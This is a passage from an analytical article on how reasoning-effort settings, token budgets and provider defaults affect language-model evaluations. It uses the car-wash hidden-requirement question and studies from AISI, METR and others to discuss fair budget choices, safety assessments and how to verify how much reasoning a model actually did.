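| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
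| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

In all seven models the car-wash curve fell with distance much as the coffee curve did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The need for the car lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount and did not flatten it. As an approximation, for a distance d,

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

where δ is the average shift, a negative number.

In GPT-OSS-20B, this produces a wrong answer at short distances and a right one at longer distances. At 10 meters, its coffee score is +4.6, or odds of about 100 to 1 for walking, and its car-wash score is +2.7, or 15 to 1. The purpose of the trip therefore cut the odds of "walk" by a factor of almost seven, but it would have had to cut them by a factor of more than 100 to change the answer.

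Greater distance alone weakens the preference for walking. With an average shift of −2.0, the car-wash score should drop below zero once the coffee score has fallen to about +2, and in the experiment it did so between 2 and 3 kilometers. The car is just as necessary at 10 meters as at 3 kilometers, so the model's correct preference for "drive" at 3 kilometers is largely due to the length of the walk.

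Oddly, GPT-OSS-20B still leaned toward walking even when the coffee shop was 100 kilometers away. It is a reasoning model, and forcing it to answer immediately may have added a lean toward "walk" that has nothing to do with distance. If so, the exact point where the car-wash answer flips is not very informative. The shift between the two curves is more reliable, because a constant lean would raise both equally and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

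GPT-OSS-120B answers the car wash question correctly at every distance because it has little preference for walking to begin with, even to a coffee shop 10 meters away. The need for the car produces a shift of −2.5, which is smaller than the shift in four models that fail. When Li and colleagues asked about replacing a flat tire at a shop 10 meters away, GPT-OSS-120B leaned slightly toward walking. It also got only 32% of HOB's presence questions right, although it could write freely before answering those.

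Li and colleagues ran similar tests in which the tempting option was either a cheaper business that didn't offer the needed service or carrying a heavy purchase home over a short distance. The curves again had similar shapes, but the requirement shifted them far enough that most of the models chose correctly at every price or distance tested. A model with a budget of zero can therefore answer some hidden-constraint questions correctly. It fails when the cue is strong and the requirement has too little weight, which seems to happen most often when the person has to bring an object along.

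### What reasoning could add

Text written before the answer would have to move the score by another 2.7 points to change GPT-OSS-20B's answer at 10 meters. The model might restate the goal to include the car, write down the requirement itself, or first choose "walk" and then find that the plan fails. The effect depends on what the model writes, and a long passage about fuel and exercise could push the score the wrong way.

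There is good evidence that stating the requirement helps. In CORE-100, Li and colleagues added a relevant clause to some questions, such as a remark that the couch is far too heavy to carry, and compared it with an irrelevant clause of the same length, about the color of the couch's cover. Accuracy was higher with the relevant clause by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, all of which often missed requirements. The other models gained at most 7 points, mostly because they had less room to improve. A model would presumably also benefit from writing such a clause itself, but we can't tell from these results how often it would do so.

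Jo's prompt studies test whether instructions can make the requirement explicit. In all 17 trials where Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly with STAR (situation, task, action, result) instructions, it restated the task as mainly about the car, for example getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it restated the task as about the person. This fits Jo's explanation that naming the goal leads to the right answer, though a model already inclined toward "drive" might also be more likely to mention the car when it restates the task.

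Giving the model facts without STAR helped less. When Jo told it that the user was at home with a 2022 Honda Civic parked in the driveway, it was right in 6 of 20 trials. Telling the model to act as an expert advisor made the typical response take 62% longer but produced no right answers. The extra writing was evidently not enough in that case, although some of it may have come after the recommendation.

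Broader evidence is less encouraging. Li and colleagues tried several prompts on CORE-100 with GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1. Asking the models to think step by step changed selectivity by at most about 0.01. Asking them to break the goal into steps or resources, an approach similar to STAR, helped DeepSeek R1 a little (+0.04) but seemed to make GPT-OSS-120B worse (−0.06). Reasoning may still help on these questions. The models ran at their default reasoning settings with or without the extra prompt, so some may have been reasoning already, and the answer format still put the choice on the first line.

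### When the answer comes first

STAR's success also depends on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with STAR alone and with STAR in a longer prompt from InterviewMate, a commercial product that coaches people during job interviews. Accuracy was 100% with STAR alone, but in the longer prompt it fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. The InterviewMate prompt has more than 60 lines, including an instruction to "Lead with specifics" and a target of 30 to 60 words for most answers.

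According to Jo, the longer prompt made the model give its answer before going through STAR. In one response from a separate manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." It then worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive. Extended thinking was off in the trials, so a model that answered first had done no hidden reasoning beforehand.

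A single response can't establish that this happened in the 40 trials with the longer prompt, and some of the results fit the explanation poorly. If order were the only problem, the steps should often have mentioned the car later on, as they did in that one response. But none of the 20 responses from the profile that scored zero mentioned that the car had to be there, at least in wording the scoring program could recognize. The model may have skipped the steps or cut them short to stay within the word target. The long prompt also differed from the short one in its role, examples and other rules. Isolating the effect of order would require keeping the prompt fixed and changing only whether the answer comes before or after the steps.

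### Whether reasoning corrects a first inclination

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, comes closer to a direct test by using Qwen3-8B, a small open model whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the model. Jo asked the car-wash question under five system prompts, 20 times each with reasoning and 20 times each without. The model recommended driving in 9 of the 100 runs with reasoning and 1 of the 100 without. If reasoning made no difference, a gap that large would arise only about 2% of the time. Reasoning therefore probably helped, but the great majority of answers were still wrong.

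The STAR instructions, which had worked so well on Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not help Qwen3-8B, which wrongly recommended walking in all 40 runs. In one reasoning passage, it weighed walking speed, weather and effort, and briefly considered that the car might already be parked near the car wash. It never worked out where the car was, and then filled in the action step with "Walk to the car wash." The model had plenty of room to reason here but spent it on the wrong question, and reasoning can even make an error harder to correct.

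Jo also looked for signs that the model was inclined toward "walk" before it wrote its recommendation, using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that then recommended walking and 5 of the 6 that then recommended driving, compared with 4 of 23 cases on unrelated text. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning sometimes overrides it at a late stage. This evidence is only preliminary, because the samples are very small and the oracle mostly failed when Jo asked it an open question instead of offering the two options.

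### Hurried people and the cognitive reflection test

Like the questions in the cognitive reflection test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005, the car-wash question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known question from the test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer, 10 cents, is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Someone who quickly answers "10 cents" may well be able to do the arithmetic, just as a model that answers "walk" may be able to work out that the car has to be at the car wash. Some of the people who chose "walk" in Rapidata's poll may have made the same kind of mistake.

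A time limit works differently from switching off a model's reasoning. A person given five seconds can think silently until the time runs out. A model without reasoning runs all its layers for every token, so extra time wouldn't help, but it can't write anything before it chooses. A closer human equivalent would be a rule that the first word you say must be "walk" or "drive", with no time limit. Truncation at an output cap is more like a deadline, but a person who runs out of time can still guess, while a truncated model may return nothing.

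The mistake is also easier to catch in the bat-and-ball question, which contains everything needed to check an answer. Adding the two prices exposes the error. The car-wash question omits the fact that the car isn't already at the car wash, so a model can confirm that walking 50 meters takes under a minute and saves fuel, and still wrongly recommend walking.

Some evidence suggests that people and models spend more effort on similar problems. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, gave GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B six sets of problems, including arithmetic, logic and judgments about causes, and compared the number of reasoning tokens with the time people had taken. Within each set, problems that took people longer also tended to take the models more tokens. The same pattern held across the sets, with a correlation of about 0.89, though that figure is based on only six sets.

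On arithmetic, however, both models wrote about as many reasoning tokens at low effort as at high effort. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting limits how much a model can reason, and that how much it reasons within that limit depends mainly on what it learned in training. If so, low effort may leave a model's reasoning on a short question unchanged, and a wrong answer at that setting need not come from reasoning cut short. Hu and Wang tested only these two models, and none of their problems was designed around a hidden requirement like the one in the car-wash question.

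## Choosing a budget to fit the claim being tested

A test at low effort is a fair test of how a model performs at low effort. It becomes misleading when someone uses the result to support a different claim. Most evaluations support one of three claims, and each calls for its own budget:

- What the model can do at best. The budget should be generous, and the evaluator should keep raising it until scores stop improving.
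- What users get. The budget should be whatever the product uses in practice, including the limits of a free tier and any automatic choice of model.
- Which of two models is better. Both models should have the same budget, in a unit that the evaluator states.

Wunderlich's car-wash test ran the models at their default settings, so it is good evidence of what a developer using those defaults would have got in February 2026. It is weaker evidence of what people using ChatGPT would have got, and it doesn't show the best that any of the models could do.

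### Raising the budget until scores stop improving

*More compute, more capability*, an article by the UK AI Security Institute, treats capability as a curve of score against the number of tokens a model may use. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is only a lower bound on capability.

Deciding whether a curve has leveled off takes a rule. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the same institute, looks at the last doubling of the budget:

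g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y(B) is the percentage score at the largest budget B, and g is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1, meaning the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 percentage points. This rule is strict for small tests. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two extra successes in the last doubling are enough for a curve to count as still rising, and with 12 tasks one is enough.

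The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger budgets than published tests normally allow. The gains differed greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
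| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough, since it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely from model to model.

Every model in this study ran at high effort, with at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. The larger budgets allowed more calls, tool use and submissions, but no more reasoning before a first answer. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budgets raised scores by 15.5 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct, and by 8.3 points when it did not. Measuring the effect of longer reasoning requires varying the amount of reasoning separately.

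More tokens do not always help, even when results still seem to be improving. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 worked on software tasks with a budget of 8 million tokens. Its results in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had not clearly leveled off, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, but the preliminary result barely changed.

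The size of a generous budget depends on the task. AISI found that the tokens a model needs for software and cybersecurity tasks rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. It estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute. If everyday questions are even roughly similar, a few thousand tokens would be plenty for the car wash question. At $20 per million tokens, 5,000 tokens cost 10 cents, so cost is a poor reason to omit a generous budget from such a test.

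### Testing what users get

If the claim is about what users get from a model, raising the reasoning budget would make the test invalid. The evaluator should use the same product, subscription and settings as those users, and leave any automatic routing on. The evaluator should also date the result, because providers change their defaults.

Accuracy should be reported separately for free and paying users. Suppose 80% of a product's users are on a free tier where the model is right 60% of the time, and the rest pay for a tier where it is right 90% of the time. Averaged across all users, the model is right 66% of the time, and the 90% figure applies only to the one in five who pay.

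The score should also come from one answer per question, because a user who asks once cannot pick the correct answer out of several. When *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counted only the first or last submission in each run without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models tended to replace a good answer with a worse one.

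Developers already make a similar distinction for safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model with identical weights. Anthropic tests Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to measure the model's underlying capabilities, and Fable to learn what the general public will experience. The card states which version each test used. A developer could also state the reasoning budget used for each test.

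### Matching budgets between two models

Each developer defines its own effort levels, so setting two models to "high" may not be a fair comparison. According to Raschka, medium effort is the lower of the two reasoning modes in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, DeepSeek V4 has only "high" and "max" apart from no thinking at all, and Thinking Machines' Inkling takes a number between 0 and 1.

A budget can be set in tokens, money or time, and the choice can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A costs $2 per million tokens and writes 200 tokens a second, while model B costs $20 per million and writes 50 a second.

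| Model and effort | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 60% | 2,000 | 0.4 cents | 10 seconds |
| A, high | 80% | 10,000 | 2 cents | 50 seconds |
| B, low | 70% | 1,000 | 2 cents | 20 seconds |
| B, high | 85% | 4,000 | 8 cents | 80 seconds |

If each model uses the best setting that fits the limit, the comparison comes out as follows:

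- At the same effort level, B wins, by 70% to 60% at low and 85% to 80% at high.
- With 4,000 tokens per question, B wins by 85% to 60%.
- With 2 cents per question, A wins by 80% to 70%.
- With 50 seconds per question, A wins by 80% to 70%, but B wins if the limit is 20 seconds or 80.

None of these is the true ranking. Real models overlap similarly. Raschka notes that in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, a smaller model at higher effort can sometimes match the score of a larger one at lower effort.

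A company buying a model will usually care most about money, though a price cut can change how models rank even if the models themselves don't change. Time matters to someone waiting for a reply, but it depends on the provider's hardware. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* leaves out exact running times because they vary so much with the provider and the setup. Tokens are easier to record and reproduce, so they suit research on how well models use their reasoning. But models split text into tokens differently, and a larger model generally needs more computation per token.

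A matched budget can also be too small for both models. AISI tracks progress in cybersecurity by estimating a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon for the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The longest task AISI lists for its cyber suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate probably involves some extrapolation.

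The larger limit also made the trend over the past year's models about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. The lower limit had concealed part of their lead, even though it was the same for every model. This is why *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range.

### Unequal budgets in claims about reinforcement learning

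DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers. Researchers measure how much such training adds by comparing a model before and after it. The comparison is misleading if the trained model gets more attempts.

Suppose the original model solves any given problem 20% of the time and the trained one 30%. With one attempt each, the gap is 10 percentage points. With eight attempts each, the chances of at least one success are 83% and 94%, a gap of 11 points. But if the trained model gets eight attempts and the original gets one, the gap is 74 points, most of it due to the extra attempts.

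Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that such mismatches recur. They retested seven published models on mathematics benchmarks under one standard setup, averaging 32 single attempts. Of 14 published scores, eight were higher than the new ones and six were lower. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Open-RS3-1.5B's score fell from 46.7% to 30.9% and STILL-3-1.5B's fell from 39.3% to 31.5%, while DAPO-Qwen-32B's rose from 50.0% to 51.6%.

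The retests don't isolate the effect of budgets, because prompts, dataset versions and scoring rules also differed from the published setups. On AIME, changing the random seed or sampling settings can move a score by 3 to 5 points. The 14 comparisons also don't directly show how much the training added, because each compares published and retested scores for the same trained model.

Tu and colleagues draw on earlier studies in which the advantage of models trained with reinforcement learning often shrank, and sometimes vanished, once the original models had as many attempts. This suggests that the training mainly made models better at picking answers they could already produce. In other studies, however, longer training led to solutions that repeated sampling from the original model did not find. Tu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works but that claims of better reasoning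 should remain provisional without better controls. They ask researchers to state the number of attempts for both models, plot accuracy against that number, and use at least three random seeds.

### Inference budgets in safety assessments

In a safety assessment, understating a dangerous capability is usually worse than overstating it. Attackers may find a capability that the evaluators missed, whereas overstating one may delay a useful product or add needless safeguards.

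AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. An attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, which widens the gap. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 40% with the smaller budget and 97% with the larger one.

AISI's results show that this concern is realistic. For about 8% of its tasks, models found a solution only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete it with a larger budget.

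Guidance on choosing a budget predates the current models. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) asked evaluators to estimate what a model could do with plausible improvements, including more computation per action. If an incorrectly set token or time limit stops a run early, METR considers the failure "spurious" and recommends that the evaluator either fix the problem and rerun the task or count it as a success. The failure is harder to classify when an agent runs out of tokens because it checks every step too carefully, since less checking might hurt it on other tasks. METR described these recommendations as untested, reasoned guesses. A companion protocol from METR (2024) called for an appropriate token budget for each task.

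METR now runs each task six times and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. AISI tests at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. AISI's cyber results may not apply to other fields, and it cites METR's work as a sign that some software tasks behave differently.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, treat budgets in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals, as a function of the attacker's budget. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This shows readers how well the model resists a persistent attacker.

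According to 4o4-ai, a website that reviewed OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI instead generally treated the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with additional computation in parallel. That assumption is plausible for how a model responds to harmful requests, but much less safe for what a model can do, because extra computation tends to change capability.

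### The case against always using the maximum

Cost is the most obvious objection. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so steady gains require exponentially more tokens. A run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so running 100 tasks five times each would cost about $5,000 per model.

Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on these tests, proposes choosing budgets by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For example, if $1 runs succeed 2% of the time, $5 runs 25% and $20 runs 40%, the cost per success is $50, $20 and $50 respectively. The $5 budget is the best value, and it would suit an estimate of what ordinary criminals could afford. But it understates what the model can do with $20 by 15 percentage points, which matters if the attacker is a government.

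Very generous tests may also give the model advantages that users may not have. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and half the runs included feedback on whether each answer was correct. Such feedback is realistic for a programmer with automatic tests or a hacker who can see whether a break-in worked, but not for someone asking for medical advice.

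Repeated attempts can inflate scores even when the total number of tokens stays the same. Splitting one long HealthBench run into ten shorter ones raised the chance of at least one success from 50% to 78%. The researchers counted a response as successful if it scored above the overall median, so a model whose scores varied around the median benefited greatly from extra tries.

The highest effort setting does not always produce the best score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally reported that the model did best on the Vending-Bench benchmark at "max" effort, but a June 2026 correction changed this to "high".

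### Time and incentives in human baselines

Human results also depend on test conditions. To measure the length of most of its tasks, METR hires skilled professionals, asks them to work as quickly as possible, and averages the times of those who succeed. According to a review of METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the models had no time limit and a generous token limit. Rushing the people is reasonable for measuring how long the work takes, but it would be unfair for comparing how often people and models get the right answer.

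METR's time horizons depend on which people finish the tasks, because it uses the geometric mean of their completion times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. With a three-hour deadline, the slowest person would drop out and the same task would count as 1.4 hours. A model that can do it would then seem to have a shorter time horizon, though the model hadn't changed. METR also thinks its estimates probably overstate how long the tasks would take in everyday professional work, because the people it hires know less about the task than someone who does such work regularly.

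Pay can also shift the results, because a bonus for speed encourages people to guess and a bonus for correct answers encourages them to check. To compare people with a model at high effort on the car-wash question, an evaluator would need to give participants more time to think than Rapidata's poll did, and a reason to get the answer right.

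## Finding out how much reasoning the model did

After choosing a budget, an evaluator has to check whether the model kept to it. A model may do no reasoning when asked for high effort, and may still reason when asked not to. The things to check, in order, are the exact model version, the effort requested, the effort applied, the reasoning tokens reported for each response, and any system prompt or interface between the evaluator and the model.

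### Which model answered

A provider can change which model a name refers to. Mistral's Magistral models always reasoned before answering. According to UK AISI's *Reasoning*, part of the documentation for the institute's evaluation tool Inspect, Mistral retired them in 2026 and now redirects requests for them to newer models whose reasoning is off by default. An old test script that requests Magistral will still run, but it may now be testing a model that does no reasoning.

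In consumer products, one name can cover several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered a fast model that answered most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model.

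The router was broken for part of August 7. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that as a result "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He also promised to adjust how the router chose and to make it clearer which model was answering, which Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) describes as a response to users' complaints. Altman didn't explain what happened to questions while the router was down, but presumably the fast model answered many that should have gone to the reasoning model. Someone testing GPT-5 in ChatGPT that day could easily have blamed the reasoning model for the fast model's mistakes.

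OpenAI has changed the routing several times since. It soon let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, after complaints that The Decoder describes. On December 11, 2025, it stopped automatically switching users of the free plan and the low-cost Go plan to a reasoning model. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's notice that free users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select Thinking. Automatic switching became an option in a settings menu for paying users in March 2026, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).

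The car-wash question spread online in early February 2026, after the December change. People who pasted it into the free version of ChatGPT without selecting Thinking were therefore testing Instant, so their screenshots are poor evidence of what OpenAI's reasoning models could do at the time.

### How developers train effort settings

In OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, the effort setting is a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning effort: low". Raschka explains that this line works only because the model learned in training to connect it with shorter or longer reasoning, so adding it to an arbitrary model would not have the same effect.

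Thinking Machines taught its Inkling model this connection by charging for tokens. During training, the system message stated the desired effort, and each token the model wrote reduced its reward by an amount that depended on that effort. The company hasn't published the exact formula, but a simple version would be

R = c − λ(e) × n

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens, and λ(e) is the cost per token at effort e. The cost is higher at low effort.

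Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and training subtracts a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens at low effort and 0.01 at high effort. If 1,000 extra tokens raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 65%, they add 0.05 to the expected reward, which exceeds the penalty only at high effort. The gain exceeds the penalty at both levels if the chance rises from 20% to 90%, and at neither if it rises from 98% to 98.5%. A model trained this way should learn to reason at length about some questions even at low effort, and to answer others immediately even at high effort.

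The model can learn when reasoning helps, but only from the questions it is trained on. If short everyday questions rarely needed reasoning in training, the model may learn to answer all of them quickly, including the few with a hidden requirement.

Other developers have trained effort levels differently. For Kimi K3, Moonshot estimated a token budget for each training problem. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct response within the budget earned 1, a wrong one within the budget earned 0, and any response over the budget earned −1, so a correct answer that ran over scored worse than a wrong one that didn't. Moonshot trained a max-effort version first, then lowered the budgets to make high-effort and low-effort versions. It did this for three kinds of task and combined the nine resulting models into one. Nvidia began training the medium setting of Nemotron 3 Ultra on examples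 that GPT-OSS-120B had written at its own medium setting. OpenAI has not explained how it trained the levels of GPT-5.6.

Because the methods differ so much, there is little reason to expect "high" to mean the same amount of reasoning in two models, even if they come from the same developer. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, and it calibrated the levels differently for Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI tunes each model separately and warns in its *Model Release Notes* that thinking time is "not directly comparable across different models".

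### The effort requested

The provider defaults that UK AISI lists, which apply when a request sets no effort level, cover the whole range:

| Default effort | Examples |
|---|---|
| None | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
| Minimal | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| Low | Grok 4.3 |
| Medium | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| High | Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
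| Max | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
| Chosen by the model | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

A test that leaves the setting out therefore compares Grok 4.3 at low effort with Kimi K3 at max.

Anthropic gives the default effort for the three Claude models in the last row as high. Whichever default is right, effort alone doesn't determine whether these models reason before answering. It affects the whole response, including the visible answer, while a separate thinking setting turns that reasoning on or off. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, all three models, as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.5, do no thinking unless the request turns it on. A researcher could therefore set Claude Opus 4.6 to high effort and still get no reasoning tokens.

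This helps us interpret Wunderlich's test at default settings, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was always right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrong. If Opper's gateway did not turn thinking on, neither model did any hidden reasoning. In that case, Opus 4.6 got the question right without it, and we can't infer from Sonnet 4.5's failures how it does with thinking on.

Setting the effort explicitly avoids the problem of unknown defaults, but the chosen level can still be too low. Anand's *The Non-Obvious Impact of Reasoning Defaults* describes using GPT-5 Nano at minimal effort to check students' files against a list of requirements. The model reported that a section was missing when it was there, and sometimes passed files that lacked one. At medium effort, the default, it used about 3,000 more reasoning tokens and checked the files correctly. This example covers a single assignment, but many evaluations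 also use a language model to grade answers, and a grader with too small a budget can mark right answers wrong.

### The effort applied

Software between the evaluator and the model may change the request, and so may the provider. These examples come from UK AISI's documentation and describe what happens when someone uses Inspect:

| Model | Effort requested | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | None | OpenAI rejects the request with an error |
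| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | The model reasons at its default effort |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | Thinking stays on, and Inspect logs a warning |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Low | The model runs at high effort |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Any level from minimal to max | The model runs at high effort |

An error is the most helpful of these outcomes because it is hard to miss. The silent changes can ruin an effort sweep. On Mistral Medium 3.5, a sweep from minimal to max would repeat the same setting, so the scores would differ only by chance. The evaluator might conclude that more reasoning doesn't help this model, although the amount of reasoning never changed.

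Gateways also translate effort settings in their own ways. For models that need a token budget instead of an effort level, the gateway OpenRouter multiplies the output cap by 0.2 for low effort and 0.8 for high, with a minimum budget of 1,024 tokens. The same model can therefore have a larger reasoning budget at low effort (6,000 tokens with a cap of 30,000) than at high effort (4,000 tokens with a cap of 5,000). Vercel, which runs another gateway, warns that its "max" setting can become "xhigh", one level lower, when the gateway sends a request to a different provider.

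Changing settings partway through a task can also turn reasoning off. If a developer switches thinking on or off after Claude calls a tool but before the result is returned, Anthropic's system disables thinking for that request without reporting an error.

A quick way to detect such changes is to run a few hard questions at every level and compare the reasoning token counts. If two levels give nearly the same counts, they may be the same setting under two names. Easy questions don't work here because a model may use few tokens on them at any level.

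### The reasoning tokens reported

The token count is the most direct evidence of how much reasoning the model did. OpenAI and Anthropic include it in the usage figures they return with each response. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a response has 348 output tokens, 312 of which are thinking tokens, leaving about 36 for the answer.

Visible reasoning is a less reliable guide because the text that Anthropic returns is a summary written by a different model, so its length doesn't show how much reasoning Claude did. Many newer Claude models return an empty thinking block by default, even when Claude has reasoned at length. An evaluator who searches for reasoning text might therefore think the model had answered immediately. If there is no thinking block at all, Claude skipped thinking for that response.

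The Inspect framework records reasoning tokens when a provider reports them, but only some providers do. When the count is missing, the evaluator should enter "unknown" rather than zero, because the model may still have reasoned.

Counting tokens for each response is especially important with adaptive reasoning, where the model determines whether and how long to reason. According to UK AISI, GPT-5.6 treats the effort setting as a ceiling and may use no reasoning tokens on a prompt it judges easy, even at higher effort levels. Anthropic likewise says in its guide that no effort level guarantees thinking on every request. In an older version of the guide, Anthropic said that Claude "always thinks" at max effort and "almost always thinks" at high. Researchers who relied on the older description may have assumed more reasoning than a newer model does.

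Adaptive reasoning is most likely to go wrong on everyday questions with a hidden requirement. These questions look easy, and the model might detect the requirement only if it reasons.

Suppose that at high effort a model reasons in 30% of its runs on the car-wash question. It is right in 90% of those runs and in 20% of the others, so its overall score is 41%. Readers would need the token counts as well as the score to see that the model usually succeeds when it reasons, and that it fails mainly because it rarely reasons.

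This comparison is fair when the runs repeat one question under identical conditions, because then only chance determines whether the model starts to reason. It would be misleading across different questions, because models tend to reason more about questions that look difficult, so the responses with the most reasoning may also have the most errors.

According to Anthropic, Claude tends to use less reasoning per request as a conversation grows. If an evaluator asks fifty questions in one conversation, the last may get less reasoning than the first, so it's safer to start a new conversation for each question.

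### Prompts that change the amount of reasoning

A few words in a prompt can increase token use more than a higher effort setting does. Raindrop's *Think harder* tested several models on three easy mathematics problems, such as counting the arrangements of the letters in MISSISSIPPI. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 averaged 424 total tokens. Adding an instruction to "think hard" and check its work raised the average to 704, more than the 662 it used at high effort without the instruction.

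Most of that increase was not in the reasoning tokens, which rose only from 42 to 54. Raindrop suggests that Opus 5 puts some of its reasoning into the visible answer when told to think harder. A count of reasoning tokens would not include that visible reasoning, so evaluators should also record total output tokens and keep the full answer to check whether the visible reasoning came before the choice.

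The effect on reasoning itself was clearer in GPT-5.6 Sol. At low effort, the same instruction raised its reasoning tokens from 60 to 114, about the same as the 113 it used at high effort without the instruction. At max effort, they rose from 144 to 210. An instruction to keep the reasoning brief usually lowered total token use. Both instructions generally had more effect in the user's message than in the system prompt. Raindrop tested only three problems, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, and it compared token use, not accuracy. The results show that prompts can change the reasoning budget, but they don't show that "think hard" would help with the car-wash question.

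The system prompt is especially worth checking, because the evaluator may not have written it. Anthropic suggests that developers who want less thinking use a system prompt that reserves thinking mainly for problems that need multistep reasoning and adds "When in doubt, respond directly." This could save money on most everyday questions, but it would probably also discourage reasoning on the car-wash question. The effect depends on the wording and the model. On Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, asking for an answer without deliberation doesn't reliably reduce thinking.

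### Changes inside a product

A company can change a product's default effort without changing the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on March 4, 2026, the company lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had found that Claude Code was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but responded much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most users stayed on medium, and on April 7 it reversed the change.

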